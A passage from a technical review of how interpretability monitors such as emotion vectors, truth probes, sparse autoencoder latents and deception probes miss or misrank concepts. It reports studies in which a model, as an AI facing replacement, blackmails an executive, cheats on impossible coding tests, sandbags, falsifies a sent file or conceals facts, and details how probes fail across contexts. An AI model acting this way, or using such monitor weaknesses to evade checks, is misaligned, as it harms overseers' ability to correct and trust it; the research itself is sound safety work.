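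A monitor could also mistake one person's emotion for a different emotion in the other. The speaker vector closest to "the other person is angry" was "sorry", with a cosine similarity of 0.36, followed by "guilty" and "docile". An operator might therefore mistake the user's anger for a hint of guilt in the assistant. Part of this overlap could come from the dialogues, because Claude wrote them and may have followed its instructions better when the two emotions naturally went together.

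Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a signal that tracks a character's emotion through a whole conversation, even when the character doesn't show it. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character expresses an emotion, hides it or talks about something else. When the character hid the emotion, the classifier picked the right one out of 15 in 76.0% of test cases, compared with 6.7% for guessing. When the character talked about a neutral topic, the classifier was right in 38.6% of cases.

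On a large collection of natural documents, however, the classifier hardly responded, and the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that it had learned quirks of its training data. The training task may also have been too easy, because an introduction to each dialogue described the emotion that one character was hiding from the other. A monitor looking for a concealed motive in real use wouldn't have such a description.

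### Calm words in a tense situation

Sofroniew and colleagues did find something in one part of this search, which used dialogues where a character feels one emotion and displays another. In one, Cameron is desperate after missing out on a badly needed promotion, but calmly tells a colleague that the person who got it will do well. They paired each of 15 hidden emotions with each of the other 14 as the displayed emotion, and used 100 dialogues for each pair.

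The vector for hidden anger is active when people say "I am not angry" or "it's okay" in situations where they might well be angry. Because the vectors for hidden emotions behaved differently from vectors for the emotions themselves, Sofroniew and colleagues call them *emotion deflection* vectors.

Steering experiments, which add or subtract a vector, support this interpretation. In one prompt, David owes someone $30,000 and has received a death threat, and a friend asks whether she can help. Without steering, the model has him admit that he is afraid. When the fear deflection vector is added, he insists that he isn't afraid of anything. When the ordinary fear vector is subtracted, he is glad she asked and explains the problem, so deflecting an emotion is different from having less of it.

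These vectors are the closest signal in the study to a separate feature for "not X". But they also depend on a situation that suggests X, so they aren't a plain complement code.

An ordinary anger monitor would largely miss this signal. The deflection vectors have little in common with the story vectors for the same emotions, and they keep about 80% of their length when the main directions of the story vectors are removed. When users insulted the model, the anger deflection vector was active during its calm replies, but the ordinary anger vector wasn't. In another transcript, the anger deflection vector became more active while the model wrote a blackmail email in polite, professional language, and the ordinary anger vector stayed low.

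The ordinary vector's low anger score may have been correct, rather than a failure to detect hidden anger. If the deflection vector represented hidden anger, adding it should make blackmail more common, but it had little or no effect. An anger monitor would miss a mismatch between the tone and the situation, which could be a useful warning sign. However, the deflection vectors were also active on some very positive prompts, for reasons that Sofroniew and colleagues couldn't explain.

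### When a low value changes behaviour

The ordinary emotion vectors had much larger effects on blackmail. In one scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a company. Alex learns that a new system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version so often recognised such scenarios as tests that it didn't resort to blackmail. They steered with a strength of 0.05, meaning the added vector was 5% as long as a typical activation.

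| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Against "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Against "calm" | 66% |

The rise to 66% shows that lowering a value can be as harmful as raising one. A monitor for desperation could miss the change if less calm and more desperation are separate causes rather than the same one.

Suppose both vectors have length 1, and let ρ be their cosine similarity. Subtracting 0.05 times the "calm" vector then changes the reading along "desperate" by −0.05ρ. If the vectors are exact opposites, ρ is −1 and the reading rises by 0.05, as it would if we added 0.05 times the "desperate" vector. If ρ is −0.5, it rises by 0.025. If ρ is 0, the reading doesn't change, so a monitor for desperation would not detect the steering until later layers responded to the reduction in calm.

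The evidence suggests considerable overlap. "Desperate" is among the words whose scores the "calm" vector lowers most, so removing calm probably adds some desperation. The two vectors also had opposite effects on cheating in programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of runs with strong steering against "desperate" and about 70% with strong steering towards it. For "calm", the rate fell from about 65% with steering against it to about 10% with steering towards it.

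However, the "desperate" and "calm" vectors aren't interchangeable. In one example, the model cheated when steered toward "desperate", but its text showed no obvious emotion. When steered against "calm", it wrote in capital letters and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. Steering strongly against "calm" often made Alex send news of the affair to the whole company, which isn't technically blackmail. You would expect such differences from two vectors that share a component but aren't the same. A better test would subtract "calm" while holding the reading along "desperate" constant, and check whether blackmail still becomes more common.

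The results for "nervous" are better evidence that an absence can matter in its own right. Subtracting that vector also increased blackmail, but the model's reasoning was confident and showed few moral doubts. The steering seems to have removed something that had restrained the model, and a monitor for desperation might well miss that. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the activations or of a negative mood.

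Steering is still artificial, because subtracting a vector can push an activation below any value it would normally have. In ordinary use, "calm" might be near zero only because nothing calming has come up. Sofroniew and colleagues also compared six versions of the blackmail prompt without steering, running each 50 times. The versions that led to more blackmail tended to have less "calm" and more "desperate" activation before the model wrote anything. That fits the steering results, but six prompts is a small sample, and the two activations again moved together.

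Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using the vectors as live monitors that trigger extra checks when desperation or anger is unusually strong. Their results are a reason to watch for unusually low calm and unusually low nervousness as well.

### A feature that is on by default

The steering experiments lowered a value from outside, but a model can also lower one itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to answer or decline a question. A "can't answer" feature is active by default. When the model recognises a name, a "known name" feature turns off the "can't answer" feature, and the model answers.

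This is the absence unit with a constant input that Hesse and colleagues described, and here it has a clear role in a language model. In simplified form, its value is ReLU(1 − r), where r is 0 for an unfamiliar name and 1 for a famous one.

The mechanism can fail if the name is familiar but the model doesn't know the particular fact. Suppose the model has often seen a scientist's name but never learned the titles of her papers, and a user asks for a title. The name makes r equal to 1, the "can't answer" feature turns off, and the model may invent a title. Lindsey and colleagues propose that many false answers arise this way. Recognizing a name appears to work separately from retrieving facts about the person, so one can succeed while the other fails.

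A monitor that uses the "can't answer" feature as a sign of ignorance would raise an alarm when the model safely declines and miss the cases where it makes something up. An alarm on low values of that feature would catch invented answers, but it would also go off for every correct answer about a famous person. Watching the "known name" feature doesn't help, because it is active for both true and invented answers.

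To catch the invented answers, a monitor also needs to detect whether the model found the fact. Let f be 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The score r − f is then 1 for a familiar name with a missing fact, and 0 for a familiar name with a known fact or an unfamiliar name with no known facts. A linear probe could compute this score, but only if the model represents f in a form the probe can read.

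## When the same concept is written differently in different contexts

A monitor meant to catch invented answers would ideally have a signal for whether a claim is true. Researchers have looked for one with *truth probes*, linear probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. Truth is also convenient for testing whether a direction keeps its meaning when the context changes, because the correct label is clear even for a negated statement such as "Paris is not in France", which is false.

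### Why a truth probe can rank negated statements backwards

The usual test has four kinds of statement: affirmative and true ("Paris is in France"), affirmative and false ("Paris is in Japan"), negated and true ("Paris is not in Japan"), and negated and false ("Paris is not in France"). A probe that reads truth should separate true from false among the negated statements as well as the affirmative ones, even if its training data contained only affirmative statements.

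Early truth probes often failed this test. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for the reason in LLaMA-2 models by reading the activations at the full stop, where information about the whole statement collects. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for negated statements about cities was opposite to the direction for affirmative ones. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and aligned in layers after that.

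Marks and Tegmark's explanation is that a probe can learn a feature that only correlates with truth, such as how closely two words are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, so an affirmative statement linking them is likely to be true and a negated one is likely to be false. The probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model assigned to a statement had a correlation of 0.85 with truth for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. Training a probe on both kinds of statement makes word association a less useful cue, and they found that it improved accuracy on other negated statements, such as ones about the meanings of Spanish words.

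In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions are involved. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, gives a simple way to compute them. The first step is to find a truth direction for each polarity:

t_A = average of affirmative true − average of affirmative false

t_N = average of negated true − average of negated false

The *general truth direction* is the sum, t_A + t_N, and the *polarity direction* is the difference, t_A − t_N. (Their lengths don't matter.) Moving along the general truth direction makes any statement look more true, while moving along the polarity direction makes affirmative statements look more true and negated ones more false.

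Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second coordinate is 2 for affirmative true and negated false statements, and −2 for the other two. Then t_A is (2, 4) and t_N is (2, −4), so the general direction is (4, 0) and the polarity direction is (0, 8). The table compares a probe trained on affirmative statements, with weights (1, 2), and a probe that uses the general direction, with weights (1, 0).

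| Statement | Activation | Affirmative probe | General probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe trained only on affirmative statements ranks negated statements backwards, scoring false ones above true ones. A linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can rank both correctly, because one coordinate tracks truth in either case. This was not possible in the earlier toy example, where the concept's sign flipped completely.

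The affirmative probe would also work if truth were the stronger coordinate, as with the salient features discussed earlier. The cosine similarity between t_A and t_N is −0.6 in the table's example, 0 if the two coordinates are equally strong, and 0.6 if truth is twice as strong. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar sequence from early to late layers.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, shows the reversal clearly. At layer 14, Vicidomini measured a cosine similarity of −0.415 between the two truth directions. The affirmative direction had an AUC of 0.981 on affirmative statements about new facts and 0.079 on negated ones. An AUC that low means the direction still separates true negated statements from false ones, but with the scores reversed, since flipping every score would give 0.921. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated statements.

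Bürger and colleagues built a detector that learns both directions from simple affirmative and negated statements. A summary of *Truth is universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on lies that a language model told in realistic scenarios, where ordinary logistic regression reached 79%. In a discussion of the work, one of its authors agreed that the general direction might be a combination of other features. If so, it could fail in an untested context, just as the affirmative direction failed on negated statements.

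### A lasting code or a stage of processing?

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, favour the view that the polarity direction is an intermediate result on the way to a better representation of truth, rather than a permanent part of how models store it. They trained a probe on affirmative city statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, but this problem disappeared in the middle layers.

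They also measured how much of the variation between true and false statements lies along each direction. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 0.38 of it and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction, whose share was falling. Explained variance grows with the square of a signal's strength, so the polarity signal at layer 7 was about twice as strong as the general one, as in the worked example.

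Bürger's team found a two-dimensional structure at layer 12 of a similar model. Poulis and colleagues conclude that this structure is a stage in the computation of truth, not a universal property of truth directions. The earlier LLaMA-2 results fit this conclusion because they show the same progression in a different model.

How far the process gets may depend on the model, and a small model might never complete it. The reversal was still strong at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, about halfway through, whereas the general direction was already ahead halfway through Llama. Marks and Tegmark saw a related effect of size. True and false "larger than" statements separated in the opposite direction from "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter version.

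Later layers may still use the polarity signal even as its share of variance falls, because a weak signal can still affect the output. A better test would be to remove that signal from late layers and check whether the model's answers about negated statements change. Poulis and colleagues didn't relate their directions to the model's answers.

A monitor attached to layer 7 isn't affected by whether the polarity signal fades in later layers. As with the probe trained on debt letters, an ordinary held-out test wouldn't reveal the problem. Searching for the strongest direction without truth labels could make the problem worse. When Vicidomini ran such a search on a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the polarity direction and only 0.157 with the general truth direction.

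### Truth directions for different facts, tasks and prompts

Removing negated statements doesn't reduce truth to a single direction either. Vicidomini also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on pairs of affirmative statements that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The test compared a method that used only the axis along which the pairs differed most with an ordinary linear probe, which can use every coordinate.

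| Statements | AUC of the single axis | AUC of the full probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The gap of 0.051 in the first row can't come from polarity, because none of the statements contains a negation. Adding a second axis didn't close the gap. Both methods did worse on CounterFact, possibly because it includes many obscure facts. The model completed only 32% of a sample of them correctly.

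The gap widened to 0.203 on the mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA. Vicidomini takes this as evidence that the truth direction varies with the kind of fact, so a single axis can't fit every kind well, while a full probe can combine several directions. That is plausible, but the table compares the mixture only with CounterFact, so some of the extra gap could come from TruthfulQA itself rather than from mixing the two.

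A truth probe can also fail when the task gets harder. Poulis and colleagues used statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, little better than guessing, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained usable information about whether the five-city statements were true, but the first probe read the wrong direction. Those statements also differ in other ways, such as length, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

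The wording around a statement can change the direction that encodes its truth, even when the statement stays the same. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth direction for simple facts ended up almost at right angles to the original one in many layers. The direction hardly changed without the word "Answer". Adding "Answer:" and an irrelevant sentence also moved it, but less. A probe trained on bare statements could therefore be reading a different direction from the one the model uses in a question-and-answer format.

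Earlier sentences can also change the score. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) placed supporting or contradicting sentences before a claim and examined how truth probes responded. Some sensitivity to context is desirable, since a premise can change which conclusions follow. But this sensitivity means a truth probe may be measuring whether a claim fits the preceding text, which isn't always the same as whether the claim is true.

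### Truth over the course of a conversation

A long conversation can reverse a truth probe's scores. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, showed this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions and gave the model each one twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". They then trained a linear probe on the activations at the answer word to separate factual answers from non-factual ones.

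The summary measure is the probe's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong answer, summed over all the questions. If the right answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong answer scores −2, the question contributes 5. If the right answer's score later changes to −1 and the wrong answer's to 2, the question contributes −3. A negative total means the probe scores the wrong answers higher than the right ones overall.

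In their simplest test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe's ranking flipped, as did the ranking of a similar probe for ethics. The probe might have learned to recognise the answer expected from the model, which normally matches the truth but doesn't on opposite day. They therefore retrained it on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, so that it had to separate facts from falsehoods in both.

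The improved probe still flipped in two longer conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues inserted these existing conversations into Gemma's context as though Gemma had taken part in them. The table shows how often Gemma's own answers were correct before and after each conversation.

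| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The probe similarly continued to separate right and wrong answers about general facts, but the total became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. The effect appeared as soon as truth was readable, about a third of the way through the model, and lasted through the later layers. Moving the monitor to a later layer therefore wouldn't have helped, although it does help with negation.

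### Role play or a change of belief?

The whole truth direction probably didn't just reverse, because within one conversation the same probe worked for general facts, such as claims about sound in space, but failed for claims about chakras. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations fit the role the model is currently playing. If so, the probe detects something like "true according to the current speaker", and the conversation changes who that speaker is.

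Several of their other tests support this. In one, two copies of a model argue in a script about whether they are conscious, and the probe's ranking switched back and forth with the speaker. This resembles the emotion vectors in Claude that differ according to whose emotion it is. Whether Gemma had produced the conversation itself or received a script from elsewhere also made little difference, so the change doesn't depend on the model having persuaded itself through its own replies.

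Stories had much less effect than the conversations did. The probe's scores barely changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious. A clearly fictional story contains false claims without requiring the model to speak as someone who believes them.

A correction also partly reversed the change. At the end of the chakras conversation, Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the user asks the model to review the earlier answers and the model criticises them. The scores for questions about chakras moved a long way back towards the facts, although the total didn't become positive. Unexpectedly, the probe separated general facts less clearly after the correction, even though the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

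Even if the role-play interpretation is right, the model may still represent the ordinary facts about chakras along some other direction. The probe was trained only on general questions, with and without the opposite-day prompt. Training a probe on many role-play conversations might reveal a direction that stays constant, and failing to find one would be stronger evidence that the information had changed.

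Whether the reversal counts as a missed alarm depends on what the monitor is for. If an operator wants to catch false medical claims, a probe that scores them as factual has failed. If the aim is to catch deliberate lies, the case is less clear, because a model playing a sincere believer in chakras isn't obviously lying. (Tests of deception monitors have to deal with this ambiguity too.)

This time, the larger models seem to be more affected. The reversal was slightly weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little, perhaps because it uses context less well. Qwen3 14B also showed the reversal on opposite day, but it wasn't accurate enough on the harder questions to be used in the other tests. An older method that finds a truth direction without labels did worse than the supervised probe in the long conversations and often misranked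 even general facts.

Lampinen and colleagues also steered Gemma along a direction that normally makes it more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same intervention made it more likely to answer "no". After the consciousness conversation, it worked as usual, so steering that works in one long conversation may not work in another. These results don't show that the direction in the main experiments causes the model's answers, because the steering used activations from before the answer and the main experiments used activations from the answer itself.

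The study covers only a few conversations, which the researchers chose partly because they were dramatic. Asking a question at the end may also change the role the model is playing. The results show that a reversal can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

### A latent with exceptions

In the experiments on truth, the model's own activations changed with the context. But a monitor that watches a single SAE latent can miss a concept even when the model represents it the same way every time. This can happen because of feature absorption. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of a latent for Asia that isn't active on "India" because a separate latent for India covers that case.

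Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and explained why SAE training produces it. An SAE has to rebuild an activation accurately while keeping the total activity of its latents low. Suppose the model adds one vector, f₁, for every word that starts with S, and another, f₂, for the word "short". The two vectors are at right angles and have length 1. The activation for "short" is then f₁ + f₂, because "short" starts with S.

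Ideally, an SAE would have one latent for each vector. Both would have a value of 1 on "short", for a total of 2. But the SAE can reduce this total by giving the general latent the weights f₁ − f₂. Its value is then still 1 on other S-words, but 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". There, the specific latent adds f₁ + f₂ to the reconstruction by itself, so the reconstruction is still perfect and the total is 1.

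If 20% of inputs are other S-words and 5% are "short", the average total falls from 0.30 to 0.25, so training favours absorption. The general latent now meets the definition of encoded absence from the work on image classifiers, because adding "short" lowers its value. However, the SAE created this code, not the language model.

Chanin and colleagues found an example in a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short", and a latent for variants of "short" activated instead. The "short" latent's vector was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's vector, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Turning off the "short" latent made the model much less likely to name the right letter. When the researchers first removed the part of its vector that pointed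 towards "starts with S", turning it off no longer had a significant effect.

The general latent's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.81. If it raised no false alarms, that score would mean it missed about a third of the S-words. A linear probe on the model's activations identified first letters better than any of the SAEs did, so the activations contained information that the individual latents did not fully capture.

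### How common absorption is and what can reduce it

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their absorption rate is the number of words an SAE misses through absorption, divided by the number a linear probe classifies correctly. If a probe recognises 1,000 words starting with S and the SAE absorbs 50 of them, the rate is 5%. A word counts as absorbed only if it activates none of the main latents for its first letter and one other latent clearly supplies the missing information.

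Absorption rates were higher in SAEs with more latents and in those that allowed fewer latents to be active at once. The first pattern is inconvenient for monitoring because people usually add latents to capture more concepts. Chanin and colleagues consider their rate an underestimate because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed information and cases where the general latent is still weakly active.

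A monitor with a threshold can miss a concept whose latent is only weakly active. In one of their simulations, the strength of the general feature varied slightly, and its latent had a value of 1.00 when the feature appeared alone but only 0.22 when the specific feature appeared too. An alarm set at 0.5 would miss the second case. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, accounts for such partial absorption. It also directly measures how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction, so the measure doesn't require turning latents off and can be used in later layers.

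Most of this evidence concerns spelling, where answers are easy to check, but the effect also occurs elsewhere. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) examined a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent activated on female words and names, including "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent didn't activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. Someone who looked only at the general latent's strongest examples wouldn't notice this exception.

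Bussmann and colleagues designed an SAE that makes such exceptions less likely. It contains smaller SAEs nested inside larger ones, and each has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. The smallest has no specific latent for "Lily", so training encourages it to keep a general latent for female names that also activates on "Lily". In a simulation where a standard SAE showed absorption, the nested one kept its general latents active. On Gemma-2-2B, it had much less absorption than standard designs, but its reconstruction was slightly less accurate.

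An SAE can also make the opposite mistake and replace several specific concepts with one general latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, and they calculate when it saves more than it costs. Suppose k related concepts are active, such as apple, banana and pear, and each differs from the general concept "fruit" by a vector of length α. If each active latent costs λ, separate latents cost λk. One general latent costs λ, plus a reconstruction error of α²k. The general latent is cheaper when

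λ > α²k / (k − 1).

With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, separate latents have a lower penalty than a general latent when two concepts are active (0.8 versus 0.9). When four are active, the general latent has the lower penalty (1.4 versus 1.6). The formula was accurate to within 15% in all 30 settings of a simulation. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on simulated data, the results closely matched the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. Tests on public SAEs for the small model Pythia-160m also supported the predicted pattern, but they compared the directions of latents and didn't measure how often a latent missed its concept.

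Their analysis also suggests a drawback of the nested design. Once an SAE has a fixed latent for "fruit", activating a specific latent for "apple" is worthwhile only if λ is below α², which is 0.25 in this example. At a λ of 0.4, the nested SAE would drop the specific latents even with two active concepts, although separate latents had a lower loss than a general one alone in the earlier comparison. An SAE built to keep a general "threat" latent free of exceptions might therefore be worse at distinguishing between kinds of threat.

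## How monitors perform on deception and misuse

If a complement code causes a monitor to miss something, the feature it watches should stay low while another feature rises. If a context-conditional feature causes the miss, the monitor should work in one setting and rank cases backwards in another. Tests of deception and misuse monitors have produced many examples of the second pattern, but a badly trained probe can produce it too. These tests show that monitors fail when the context changes, but they don't trace any failure to a complement code, because the researchers didn't search for a separate "no deception" or "no misuse" feature.

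### One probe for all kinds of deception

The standard way to train a deception probe is to tell the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then supply the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. The model doesn't have to lie, and the probe learns to identify which instruction the model was given from the activations on the reply. The probe skips the last five tokens so that it has to rely on the model's apparent intention rather than on whether the statement turns out to be true.

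In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and choice of tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, while each of the other factors explained less than 3%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

They also wrote instructions for 16 specific types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. Across ten test sets, the standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a few held-out examples, raised this by 0.032. Choosing the best type-specific probe separately for each test set raised it by 0.108.

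The larger gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its test results, and the best of 16 scores will be partly luck. But the ranking wasn't all luck. When they split a test set in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. On artificial test sets where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types.

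Probes trained on examples from the test sets did far better, with AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained something that separated honest replies from deceptive ones, although the probes may have detected something other than deception.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked at why a probe trained on one kind of deception misses another. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a task. Its AUC was only 0.606. They then took the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most and trained a new probe on sandbagging examples using only those directions. The new probe's AUC was 0.869.

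Yoo and Skapars used sandbagging examples to help choose about 14 of these directions. A probe restricted to them reached 0.832, even with weights learned from role-play. Most of the useful signal was therefore available in the original training data, but mixed with cues that didn't carry over to sandbagging. Those cues could include combinations of deception and context, like the coordinate ck in the earlier toy example, and features unrelated to deception, such as the style of the role-play.

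### When a probe ranks true answers below false ones

One of Natarajan's test sets pressures the model to lie about facts it knows. The standard probe had an AUC of 0.374 there, so it tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The standard probe flagged the truthful answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

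von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested a similar idea with 15 personas that reject established facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Each model answered yes/no questions both as a normal assistant and in character. Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well, but the instructions alone gave away which was which. The researchers therefore put both answers after the same persona instructions. In Llama 3.3 70B, the AUC of a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438. A probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

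In another test, the correct answer broke an instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The model was told to use square brackets when answering a question such as "What is 7 + 6?", and the two answers were (13) and [11]. All but one of the earlier probes had AUCs between 0.032 and 0.393, so they mostly ranked the wrong answers that followed the instruction as more truthful. The other probe had an AUC of 0.956, but it ranked answers almost entirely backwards in some of the other tests.

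An AUC of 0.032 resembles the reversed scores on negated statements, and it can occur even if the model stores truth the same way in the two settings. In the training data, honest answers usually also follow the instructions, so a probe can learn to detect obedience. Its ranking then reverses when obedience requires a false answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) draws the same parallel with polarity and warns that a below-chance score alone doesn't show that the truth has been lost.

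von Klinski's team then trained a new linear probe on simple true and false statements, including examples where the instructions demanded the wrong answer. Its AUC was 0.976 when true and false answers followed the same persona instructions. A single direction therefore worked well across the personas, which is evidence against the idea that the model reverses its truth direction whenever it plays a role.

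However, these were short exchanges, and Lampinen's truth probe reversed in long conversations even though its training data included opposite-day questions. The new tests may also have missed some misleading cues. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for misleading cues, but its AUC was only 0.171 with shared persona instructions.

### False denials of knowledge

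A model can lie about an absence by denying knowledge it has. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on models that were asked whether they knew how to carry out a hazardous task. A denial counted as a lie if the model had shown elsewhere that it had the knowledge.

An ordinary linear probe trained on other kinds of lies had an AUC of 0.14 on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B's false denials at an early layer, and 0.13 about two thirds of the way through the model. At the default threshold, it detected 1% of the lies at the early layer and almost none at the later one.

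A different method adds the question "Was your last response deceptive?", fills in "No" as the answer, and reads the activations there. A probe reading activations two thirds of the way through the model had an AUC of 0.12 when trained on other lies and 0.95 when trained on half of the denial test set. Both versions read the same position, so the information was present, and the first failed because it had learned the wrong direction.

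Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents false denials in the opposite way from direct fabrications. This is possible, but the probe may instead have learned something found in fabrications but not in denials, such as confident detail. A model that claims not to know how to do something dangerous may also look like a cautious, well-behaved assistant.

The word "not" probably doesn't fully explain the reversal. A probe designed to separate truth from polarity did no better, with AUCs of 0.14 and 0.15. The reversal was also milder in Gemma 2 27B, where the ordinary probe scored 0.35. Using all the SAE latents instead of the raw activations didn't help, giving an AUC of 0.31.

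*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) looks for knowledge rather than deception. It has the model process a written denial after questions it can answer and after questions nobody can answer, then takes the difference between the two sets' average activations at the denial's tokens. The resulting direction can reveal knowledge behind a false "I don't know". The monitor in the earlier "can't answer" example lacked this evidence of whether the model had found the fact. The transcript often can't provide it, because a true denial and a false one can use the same words.

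### Are omissions harder to detect?

Omission, where a reply leaves out something the user should know, is the form of deception closest to an absence, but the model may still represent the missing fact. For example, a model may strongly represent a failed payment while its report mentions only what went well. To identify the omission, a monitor has to detect both that the payment failed and that the report doesn't mention it.

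*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared omission with fabrication in Llama-3.1-70B. Each scenario included a true fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to deceive, while others only gave it a reason to. Linear probes sorted the replies into fabrications, omissions and honest answers. The table shows the percentage of each type that the probes identified correctly.

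| Training replies | Test replies | Fabrication | Omission | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 92.5% | 77.1% | 94.5% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 100% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 16.4% | 39.3% | 99.5% |

The probe trained on spontaneous deception identified a smaller share of omissions than of fabrications. In the last row, the probe identified a larger share of omissions, but it performed badly on both. Moving from instructed to spontaneous deception therefore reduced performance much more than moving from fabrication to omission.

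Omissions may also be easier to detect than these results suggest. A language model labelled the spontaneous replies, and it sometimes counted a reply as an omission for not repeating every detail, even when the reply contained everything the user needed. The three-way test also counts an omission mistaken for a fabrication as an error, although a monitor that only flagged deception would still have caught it. A probe that only separated deceptive replies from honest ones had an AUC of 0.981 on spontaneous deception.

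*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) also reports a gap between instructed and spontaneous deception. Its detector separated instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, but at its normal threshold it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper describes the missed lies as subtle, so they may have been hard to recognise for reasons unrelated to how the model encodes them.

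### Concealment by agents

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use simulated email, shopping and music services. In one task, an agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable, so it wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, and told the user it had sent the printable label. This was *falsification*, an explicit false claim. In *concealment*, the agent's report leaves out an important fact the agent knows, and in *equivocation*, the report uses evasive wording to obscure a problem.

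The researchers trained a probe for each type and tested the probes on transcripts from Gemini agents. They set the thresholds using neutral turns, so the false-positive rates below are per turn, not per task.

| Detector | Deceptive transcripts | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
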